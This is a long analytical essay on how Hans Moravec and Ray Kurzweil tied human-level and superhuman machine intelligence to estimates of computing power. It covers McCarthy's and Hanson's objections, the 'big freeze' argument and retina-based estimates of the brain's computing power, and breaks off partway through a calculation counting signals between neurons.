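# Defining superhuman machine intelligence by computing power, from Moravec to Kurzweil

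## Defining intelligence by computing power

From the 1970s to the 2000s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to work out when machines would become as intelligent as people. Each estimated how much computation a human brain performs, plotted how fast computers were getting cheaper, and used the trend to predict the year when a machine as powerful as a brain would cost about $1,000. Both arrived at the 2020s. Kurzweil also extended the curve to a year when new machines would have many times the computing power of all human brains combined. This method suggests a compute-equivalence definition of intelligence: a machine is human-level when its computing power equals that of one brain, and superhuman when its power exceeds that of one brain, or of all brains. Both men's own texts are more complicated than this definition, which is easy to attribute to them.

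Moravec worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University. In a short retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he traces the idea to the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer see in stereo and found that the mainframe was far too slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's first rough estimate was that they were a million times too slow. He developed the argument in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998–99). A chapter of *Robot* also appeared as a paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

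Kurzweil came to forecasting from industry. He had already pioneered optical character recognition and synthesisers that could mimic real instruments, according to Honigmann's (2024) review in *The Spectator*. His books on the subject are *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He uses "the Singularity" to mean a profound transformation of human capability, which he expects in 2045.

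### Units, and whose power to count

Moravec measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers. The original Apple Macintosh of 1984, which people thought very fast, ran at half a MIPS. Moravec puts the human brain at 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second), equal to two hundred million of those Macintoshes. Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps) and prefers a more cautious estimate of 10^16 cps for the brain. One can treat instructions per second and calculations per second as roughly comparable. A personal computer of 2005 did more than 10^9 cps, as much as about two thousand Macintoshes. Engineers today mostly count FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s, the number of these per second.

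None of these units is very exact. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges between Moravec and his readers, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design, and may be of little use for comparing two very different systems. Sandberg accepted the unit anyway, because there was no better one and the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Moravec answered that MIPS were just a convenient notation, and that his various benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two.

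In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil's projections for 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network's connections, which he estimates are at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. By his own account, this choice makes his projected dates about six years earlier.

These comparisons leave out memory almost entirely. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, but he also noticed that computers throughout their history had about one megabyte for each MIPS. He thought brains had the same ratio, in which case a single number would be enough to describe both speed and memory.

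It matters more whose computing power is counted. The measure may be the power of a single machine, the power a fixed sum of money buys (price-performance), or the combined power of all the world's machines. In 1998 the best supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain. An ordinary personal computer of the time did a little over 100 MIPS, nearly a million times less than the estimate, according to the figures in *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec's preview of a chapter of *Robot*.

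Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost around $1,000. Kurzweil also tracks how much computing power $1,000 buys. He observes that it took ninety years for $1,000 to buy the first MIPS, and that by 2001 the industry was adding another MIPS per $1,000 every day. He projected that a supercomputer would match one brain by 2010 and a personal computer around 2020, so the choice of machine alone shifts the date by a decade. A third measure is the world total, which is what $1,000 buys multiplied by the number of thousands of dollars that people spend on computers. Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on a total of this kind, for the machines produced in a single year.

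### A definition, a proxy and a forecast

Three claims about computation and intelligence often get run together here, and it takes different evidence to support each of them.

Under the compute-equivalence definition, superhuman intelligence consists in having more than brain-equivalent computation, the computing power thought necessary to do what a given brain does. To determine whether a machine meets this definition, we need to know only its speed.

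A weaker claim is that computation is a proxy for intelligence. More computation indicates more intelligence, much as a city's electricity use indicates the size of its economy without being the economy. A proxy can be useful only within a certain range, and finding the limits of that range requires data.

The forecast is that AI of a given level will arrive at about the time the hardware for it does. This is a claim about what limits progress in AI, and someone could accept it while thinking that speed has nothing to do with the nature of intelligence. They might think, for instance, that programmers discover the right programs only once they have machines fast enough to try them on.

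In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil himself gives what may be the best counterexample to the definition, an ordinary rock. He calculates that a kilogram of rock stores at least 10^27 bits in the states of its atoms and that each bit changes about 10^15 times a second, which makes 10^42 calculations per second. That is about ten trillion times the power of all human brains on Earth, even on his highest estimate for a single brain. Almost none of this computation does useful work, because the atoms are arranged effectively at random. Kurzweil therefore introduces computational efficiency, the fraction of an object's computation that is useful, which for the rock is 10^-42. But usefulness depends on what an object achieves, so a definition that relies on it to exclude rocks from superhuman intelligence is no longer based on computing power alone.

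Moravec never states the definition either. A chart in *Robot*, *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), places animals, people and machines on a scale of MIPS and megabytes. According to its caption, each entity is given the power and memory of the smallest universal computer that could mimic its behavior. A universal computer is one that can run any program, within the limits of its speed and memory. Moravec therefore starts from what a thing does and asks how much computing power is needed to imitate it.

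A computer would need 100 million MIPS to imitate a person, but the same person working as a general-purpose calculator manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates 3 million MIPS at chess and a thousand at anything else. Moravec wrote that a computer of 100 million MIPS "may be programmed" to think like a human, so the program would still have to be written. The size of the smallest computer that will suffice also depends on how good the program is, and in 1998 nobody had a program for a human mind.

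Still, Moravec does not always keep to his own rating. He says that Navlab, a self-driving van with 100 MIPS on board, has mental power similar to that of a housefly with 100,000 neurons. Nobody had shown that Navlab's computer could imitate a fly. Moravec gets the comparison by allowing each neuron a thousandth of a MIPS, rather casually using equal computation as a proxy for equal mental power. He asserts the forecast outright in the opening sentence of the paper's abstract, where he says that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

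Other readers pressed Moravec on software. In the peer commentary, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese state programme of the 1980s, had advertised its machines by their logical inferences per second and that not much came of it. Duch wrote that both speed and the proper structure of the machine are necessary. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, whereas he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. His reply supports the claim that too little computation rules intelligence out, which Duch had not denied, but it doesn't show that enough computation produces intelligence.

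Kurzweil explicitly grants Duch's point. Both the 2001 essay and the 2005 book describe hardware capacity as "necessary but not sufficient" for human levels of ability, among which he includes musical talent, creativity, moving about in the world and responding properly to emotion. He expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain and to take about a decade longer than the hardware, with a $1,000 machine reaching the power of a brain in about 2020 and the programs to match arriving in about 2030. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he says that the hardware requirement, controversial in 1999, had become a mainstream view and that the dispute had moved on to the algorithms.

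Yet Kurzweil keeps writing as though computing power were intelligence itself. The 2001 essay lists dates for "one Human Brain capability" and "one Human Race capability", by which he means only 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^26 cps. He dates the Singularity to 2045 because he expects the computing power produced that year to be about a billion times that of all living human brains, and he calls this computing power "the intelligence created". The research group AI Impacts set out the calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and noted that it leaves out software progress.

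This may not be a contradiction. If the software is ready by about 2030, it will be about 15 years old by 2045, and each further machine running it might add intelligence in proportion to its speed. This seems the fairest way to read Kurzweil, but it makes him consistent only by assuming that computing power remains a proxy for intelligence over a billionfold increase in computation, a range in which nobody in 2005 had measured how intelligence responds.

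A forecast of superhuman machine intelligence can rely on estimates of computing power without treating that power as a definition or measure of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used brain estimates much like Moravec's, and a critic, Ellen Jenkins, accused him of equating levels of intelligence with processing power. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), Bostrom replied that he had used processing power to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human cognition, not to measure or define intelligence, and that the intelligence of the result would also depend on the software.

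### Definitions by performance

The older way to define a superhuman machine is by what it can do. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He supposed that computers might come to pulse a million times faster than the brain, but he used this figure only to argue that the machine would have to do very many things in parallel. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, so defining the machine by performance does not prevent errors in predicting when it will arrive.

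Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997) defines a superintelligence, in words close to Good's, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than a single person does (you cannot have a conversation with the scientific community). A definition based on computing power would include them, because thousands of brains compute more than one.

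Definitions like these don't include a number that can be measured. In 1998, anyone with old price lists could plot MIPS per $1,000 over time, which nobody could do for general wisdom. I suspect readers of the time already knew that MIPS per $1,000 was rising.

### From a gap in power to a number of years

The step from power to dates takes one line of arithmetic. If computing power keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

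years to wait = doubling time × log2(power needed / power available)

where log2 of a ratio is simply the number of doublings that it takes to cover it. Moravec gives a small example in the peer commentary. Suppose that a researcher's workstation has 100 MIPS, that full human performance requires 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, log2 of a million is very nearly 20, and so the wait is about twenty years.

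In this formula, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power can change the forecast less than a moderate error in the doubling time. Suppose computing power doubles every year and the forecast wait is twenty years. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than Moravec thought, computers need only about ten more doublings, so the wait grows to thirty years. If the estimate of the brain stays the same but power doubles every two years, the wait grows to forty.

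The formula has no term for software. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers spend those twenty years writing programs, and he assumes they will succeed when their workstations reach 100 million MIPS, and no sooner.

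## Moravec's argument that hardware sets the pace of AI

Moravec left software out of the formula because he believed that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get more computing power. He never set out the argument for this hardware-pacing claim in steps, but his papers from 1976 to 1998 seem to rely on four premises:

- AI researchers have worked with machines far too slow to do what brains do.
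- When researchers got faster machines, their programs soon did more. While the machines stayed the same, so did the programs.
- With enough computing power, researchers can find the remaining programs by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence to guide them.
- Researchers' own machines will keep getting faster as computers get cheaper.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

In the mid-1970s most AI laboratories used the PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at a little under 1 MIPS. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) calculated that it would take 160 seconds to perform one of the simplest steps in vision, subtracting from each point of a million-point picture the average brightness around it. Human eyes take in about ten such pictures a second, so the machine was 1,600 times too slow for this step alone, and Moravec supposed that the visual system performs about a thousand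 such steps in succession. This calculation was one basis for his estimate that AI's machines were a million times too slow.

Moravec compared AI research to the early days of flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but it was very difficult with a weak, heavy engine, and people refined their aerodynamics only after they had flown some bad aeroplanes. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Faster computers would let researchers test schemes that were then too slow to try, and use the results to improve them. He complained that the most influential people in AI wanted the field to resemble theoretical physics, finding the laws of intelligence before building the machines. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had begun by looking for universal laws of rocket construction.

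His adviser McCarthy was one of those influential people. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. At the end of that decade, McCarthy wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) that progress in the theory of AI had been disappointingly slow, mainly because of wrong or inadequate ideas about method. He didn't mention computing power. McCarthy liked to joke about how much genius the field still needed. Moravec remembered the requirement as two Newtons and three Einsteins, while Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives it as 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

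McCarthy replied to the essay within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He also still thought existing computers were fast enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. This is a big concession because a forecast of when AI will arrive depends only on the shortest path, even if a cleverer programmer could in principle have managed with less computing power.

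McCarthy's sharpest objection was to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but needed too much computing. McCarthy called this simply false. He pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would take nine hours. If Moravec really had the program, McCarthy argued, he could run it on a single picture and show that it worked.

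I think McCarthy is right that slowness alone can't stop anyone from demonstrating a program, but it can stop them from finding one. If each picture takes two days, a researcher gets fewer than two hundred trials a year, and most first attempts at a vision program fail. Moravec made a similar point in 1998 about programs that took an hour or so to pick objects out of a cluttered bin. For anything much more elaborate, he wrote, "research careers are too short". The hardware-pacing claim is most plausible as a claim about how many experiments researchers can run.

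McCarthy and Moravec disagreed partly because they were looking at different problems. McCarthy's 1973 memo treated vision as mostly separable from the main problem of AI, whereas Moravec worked almost entirely on it. In a later article, *Robots, After All*, Moravec allowed that it had been defensible in the 1970s to think any human skill could be achieved with 1 MIPS, since reasoning and game-playing programs were then performing at modest human levels. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for the website Edge, he called the belief that existing hardware was sufficient "preposterous for sensing", though plausible for reasoning.

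McCarthy did not change his mind. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether another factor of 1,000 in speed, or bigger neural nets, would produce human-level AI. He answered no, though today's leading AI systems are very big neural nets. He thought human-level AI might be 5 years away or might be 500. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, if only people had known how to program them. He added that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers must lack understanding of the task, but by that standard no success achieved with more computing could count as evidence against him.

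### What programs did with more power

Moravec's 1998 paper offers evidence from thirty years of computer vision. He matched levels of computing power with what programs could do at each of them:

| Computing power | What vision programs could do | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Simple real-time tracking |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
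| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long drives by the Navlab van |
| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Bin-picking programs |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because Moravec was forecasting when he wrote that 1,000 MIPS "will be adequate", and he got the figure of 10,000 by scaling up from the programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS.

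Moravec found a similar pattern in programs that read text. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. The Sphinx II speech recognition system of 1992 ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

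In these cases, ability and computing power rose together, but programming methods changed at the same time. At 1 MIPS the best programs were small and finely hand-crafted, while at 100 MIPS programs that learned from data did better. Someone on McCarthy's side could say that learning was the new idea the field had been waiting for. Moravec would answer that researchers couldn't use it until their machines could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable numbers. Both may be true, and the paper has no case that separates the two explanations, such as an old program on a new machine or a new program on an old one. Sphinx II also needed training data, which faster processors don't supply, in the form of hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

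In 1979 Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, crossed a room using stereo vision on a computer of about 1 MIPS. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, each metre took about ten minutes of computing and the whole crossing took five hours. At 100 MIPS the same program would have needed about six seconds a metre, but it would have made the same mistakes, and the Cart blundered every few tens of metres. On an outdoor run described by Moravec (1980), it steered around two obstacles and hit the third. The Cart tracked only a few dozen points, and its sparse maps were barely adequate. Denser maps would have needed more computing, which supports Moravec's argument, but somebody would still have had to write the program that made them.

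### The big freeze

Many AI researchers in the 1990s thought that human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced so little. Moravec replied that the field had stood still for thirty of those years, a period he called "the big freeze". From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

Moravec recounts that the computers used for AI stayed at about the same speed from the 1960s to the late 1980s because laboratories had less money to spend on each one. In the 1960s they had defence funding and $10 million machines. They had to manage with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The number of researchers had grown, so the field used falling prices to buy more computers instead of faster ones. By 1990,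 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and nobody needed a cheaper machine. The power of individual AI programs then roughly doubled every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read, recognise speech and drive.

Moravec says that AI barely advanced during three decades in which its machines hardly got faster, then took off within a few years of getting more power. If new ideas set the pace, those decades of thinking should have moved the field forward. This is probably his best argument, but he overstates how little happened in that period. Moravec himself listed some of the progress in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). An MIT program developed over ten years did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people. Other programs interpreted English sentences with a restricted grammar, or spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. Better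 programs must account for a good part of this progress, since the machines had hardly changed.

The freeze also casts doubt on the premise that researchers' machines get faster as computers get cheaper, since for thirty years they didn't. In 1976 Moravec expected falling prices to make enough computing power for human equivalence affordable in about ten years. A price curve shows what a laboratory could buy with a fixed sum, but the sum may shrink or the laboratory may spend it on more people.

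### Chess, the exception

Computer chess was such good publicity that IBM, Control Data, Cray and other manufacturers lent their best machines to it, and chess programs improved steadily during the decades in which Moravec thought the rest of AI stood still. Their rating rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. Moravec attributes the improvement to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

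Moravec uses chess as his comparison group, a part of AI that had the computing power and made progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because he says the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers.

McCarthy accepted the facts but drew the opposite lesson. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review of a book on computer chess, he wrote that a machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and he took this as a measure of how poorly people understood intelligence. Early programs had picked out promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do. Around 1969 programmers gave this up and let the machine examine every move, which worked better because the early programs had sometimes ignored good ones. McCarthy compared the result to what genetics would be like if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for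 racing, with some science but mainly very fast fruit flies. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation.

Chess programs could examine everything, he explained, because a chess position offers only about 40 moves. Go offers up to 361. Examining every sequence of four moves means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and up to 17 billion in Go. Go programs of the 1990s were weak, and McCarthy blamed this on the lack of a method for dividing a position into parts. He later acknowledged that Go had attracted less effort than chess, so this isn't a clean comparison either. Still, it shows that the value of another thousandfold increase in computing depends a great deal on the problem.

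### Whose computer, and which fields?

The economist Robin Hanson opened the 1998 peer commentary by asking whose computing power set the pace of AI. If the median researcher's did, he argued, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest should speed up progress. If the pace depended on the largest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how large that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

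Moravec replied that the field could never afford a real supercomputer and that the cheap substitutes had disappointed. A few AI laboratories had received Connection Machines with 4,096 processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS, so two of those would have done as well. As for firing people, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would give each a hundred times more computing power, worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%.

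Hanson objected that if a tenth of the funding went to a hundredth of the researchers, each would still have ten times as much as before. Moravec did not endorse this plan. He admitted that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", and claimed only that computing power was the pacing factor under current circumstances. He said companies would look for the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". This narrower claim is much easier to defend than the original but less useful to a forecaster, because circumstances can change a good deal in twenty years.

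Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because these fields seemed to need so much computing. They preferred problems where the main thing missing seemed to be knowledge. If they were right, Moravec had picked the fields where his claim was most likely to hold. A faster processor does little for Cyc, for example, the project begun in the 1980s to encode common sense as a vast collection of facts.

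Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson immediately asked whether acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec gave no definite answer, but he expected bigger AI systems to need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

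Moravec's own paper includes an example of reasoning that depended on computing power. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS the run would have taken nearly five years, and I doubt anyone would have started it. So a lack of computing power could hold up work on reasoning too, at least where reasoning meant a long search.

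Włodzisław Duch, who had brought up Japan's Fifth Generation project, listed problems that he did not expect speed and memory to solve, including how to represent complicated knowledge, how to represent time and space, and whether intelligence needs a body. He wrote that the right structure was fairly simple for chess, harder for Go and harder still for everyday thinking. He added that copying the brain would not avoid the problem, because researchers could simulate either a few neurons well or many neurons too crudely to do the same job. Besides asking about the mouse, Moravec appealed to evolution, which had built brains through small steps that were each useful. If blind trial and error could find those steps, he argued, engineers could too. He also pointed to robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but by then drove across the country. That progress is good evidence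 that robots had lacked computing power, but not that they had lacked nothing else.

### A thousand researchers or ten

Moravec's example of a twenty-year wait comes from a small model he sent in ten days after Hanson's first question. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The cost of computing halves every year, and a thousand researchers have fast enough machines in year 20. Moravec asked what would happen if the field fired some of them and divided their computers among the rest. The last column below, which is not in his model, multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years they have.

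| Researchers | Power of each one's computer | Hardware ready | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | Year 14 | 140 |

Each halving of the workforce doubles the power of everyone's machine, which saves one year. With ten researchers left, each has a supercomputer costing $10 million a year. Moravec ignores the salaries the field saves. If the ten also received that money, each could spend nearly $20 million on computing and save about one more year.

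Moravec didn't believe that the ten would succeed, because he thought they couldn't do enough trial and error in the time. Information technology had been retracing the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster than nature, but only because hundreds of thousands of people had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten did succeed, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run in year 14. At the rate he assumed costs would halve, it would take nearly seven more years to fall to the price of a workstation, so affordable AI would still arrive in about year 20.

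Moravec's lottery-ticket analogy implies that discovering the programs takes work that hardware does not do, since ten people with adequate hardware would still fail for lack of trials. AI would therefore arrive only once the machines were fast enough and the researchers had made all the discoveries. Hardware sets the pace only if the discoveries come first, as Moravec assumes they would with a thousand researchers.

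This assumption matters more than any other part of the model. Suppose the discoveries take exactly 20,000 researcher-years, so that the thousand researchers finish just as their machines become fast enough. Then 500 researchers would need forty years, and firing half the field would delay AI by twenty years instead of bringing it forward by one. Concentrating the computers also doesn't increase the field's total computing. However the field shared out its machines, by year 14 it would have done only about a sixty-fourth of the computation it would have done by year 20.

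Moravec argued that the number of trials was manageable. Evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and he thought engineers had already done much of the same work. But he had no figure for how many trials remained or how many a researcher could complete in a year. Hanson said the model needed what economists call a production function, in this case a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, he observed, the model did not rule out the strange plan of stopping all research at once and hiring millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That plan would make sense if a very large workforce could be as productive per person as a small one.

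## Estimating the computing power of a human brain

The twenty-year wait in Moravec's model ends when a workstation reaches 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the computing power of a human brain. He based this estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In the 1990s the retina was one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and Moravec had spent much of his career writing programs that did a similar job.

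### From the retina to the whole brain

A human retina contains about 100 million neurons. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating whether the light there differs from the light beside it (an edge) or from the light a moment earlier (a motion). Moravec counted this as a million detections per image, at ten images a second, and multiplied:

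- 1 million detections × 10 images a second = 10 million detections a second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions each = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the brain

Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to find one edge or motion in comparable video. The factor of 100,000 is roughly the ratio of the brain's volume (about 1,500 cubic centimetres) to the retina's.

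The 100 instructions are enough only if a ganglion cell does no more than a simple edge detector. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives estimates of this kind less weight, partly because it is uncertain how much computation would fully replicate what the retina does. Some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher, though Carlsmith considers them very weak evidence.

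The size ratio also depends on which parts of the retina one counts. In a later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, Moravec compared weights instead of volumes. He put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that, which gives 75 million MIPS, or 100 million in round numbers. Kurzweil, retelling the argument in 2005, describes a retina two centimetres wide and half a millimetre thick, and explains that only a fifth of that thickness processes the image, while the rest captures it. A disc of that size has a volume of about 0.16 cubic centimetres and would fit into the brain only about 10,000 times, so counting the whole retina would cut the estimate to 10 million MIPS. Leaving out the light-catching layers seems reasonable, since the rest of the brain has nothing like them, but it raises the estimate by a factor of five or more.

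### Neurons or volume?

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and estimated 10^13 calculations per second. His 1998 figure is ten times higher because it scales by volume instead. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume but, by the highest counts available in 1988, only about 10,000 times as many neurons. With the 100 billion neurons that Moravec gives in 1998, the neuron ratio falls to 1,000, and scaling by neurons yields 10^12 calculations per second.

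Switching to volume leads Moravec to credit the average neuron in the brain with a hundred times as much computation as the average neuron in the retina, only because it has a hundred times as much space around it. A retina of 100 million neurons at 1,000 MIPS performs 10 instructions a second per neuron, while a brain of 100 billion neurons at 100 million MIPS performs 1,000.

Anders Sandberg objected to this in the peer commentary that Hanson opened. He thought that differences in tissue structure ruled out a comparison by volume, and that by neuron count the brain was only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This must be a slip, because a smaller ratio gives a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, so by his reasoning Moravec's figure was too large.

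Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of material and energy. He expected brains to maximise computation per cubic centimetre, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (the connections between neurons) might compute as much as fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

The two rules give very different estimates for the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. It holds about three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book. Scaling by neurons therefore implies that the cerebellum does about three quarters of the brain's computing, while scaling by volume implies a tenth. Most of its cells are tiny, but each of its large Purkinje cells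 receives about 200,000 inputs, compared with about a thousand for a typical neuron. Counting all these cells equally seems hard to defend, so Moravec probably had the stronger argument, although he had no measurement showing that computation is proportional to volume either.

Sandberg's more serious objection was that the retina may not represent the brain. The retina is a highly optimised, repetitive structure that has to be flat, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. The Foresight Institute's writer drew the opposite conclusion from a similar contrast. Unlike the retina, the brain learns and consists mainly of bundles of wiring, which the writer treated as adding no computing power. The writer therefore considered Moravec's figure a reasonable upper bound and 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second a better guess.

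Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his estimate could be wrong in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But evolution had more freedom with tissue that did not have to be transparent, which would make the estimate too low.

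### The check against chess

Moravec supported the retina estimate with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov and was rated at 3 million MIPS for chess, about 1/30 of the retina-based figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30.

But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate he was trying to check, and he could have justified almost any other estimate the same way. If the brain had 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would be 3/10. On Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second, it would be about 1/3,000. Neither is obviously less plausible than 1/30 for a brain that evolved for other purposes.

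Comparing Kasparov with Deep Blue could rule out only estimates below 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov can't use more than his whole brain. It rules those out only if his way of playing takes as much computation as Deep Blue's, which examined vastly more moves. If McCarthy was right that chess machines needed many millions of times as much computing as people, Kasparov was using the equivalent of 1 MIPS or less, and the match gives no useful information about the computing power of the rest of his brain.

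Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also took part in the peer commentary, drew a stronger conclusion from Deep Blue's rating than Moravec did. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could replace each of its 256 chess evaluators, so a high-end desktop computer could match Deep Blue with less than $6,000 of added hardware. Because the chips could be reprogrammed for other tasks, he thought human-level AI would then be "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec replied that he looked forward to seeing what programmable chips could contribute. However, a machine's rating at one task on circuits suited to it is a poor guide to its power at other tasks, and this objection also applies to using Deep Blue as a measure of the brain.

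Moravec (1998) derives the same 100 million MIPS from the retina alone in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a preview of part of *Robot*, so the estimate does not depend on chess.

### Counting signals between neurons

Sandberg also made an estimate that did not use the retina. He started from about 30 billion cells in the cortex, which seem to form columns of around 100 neurons, each column representing a single "state" or unit of thought. He put the number of columns at 10^8 and supposed that each one connects to about 1% of the others:

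- 10^8 columns × 10^6 connections each = 10^14 connections
- 10^14 connections × 100 spikes a second = 10^16 spike events a second

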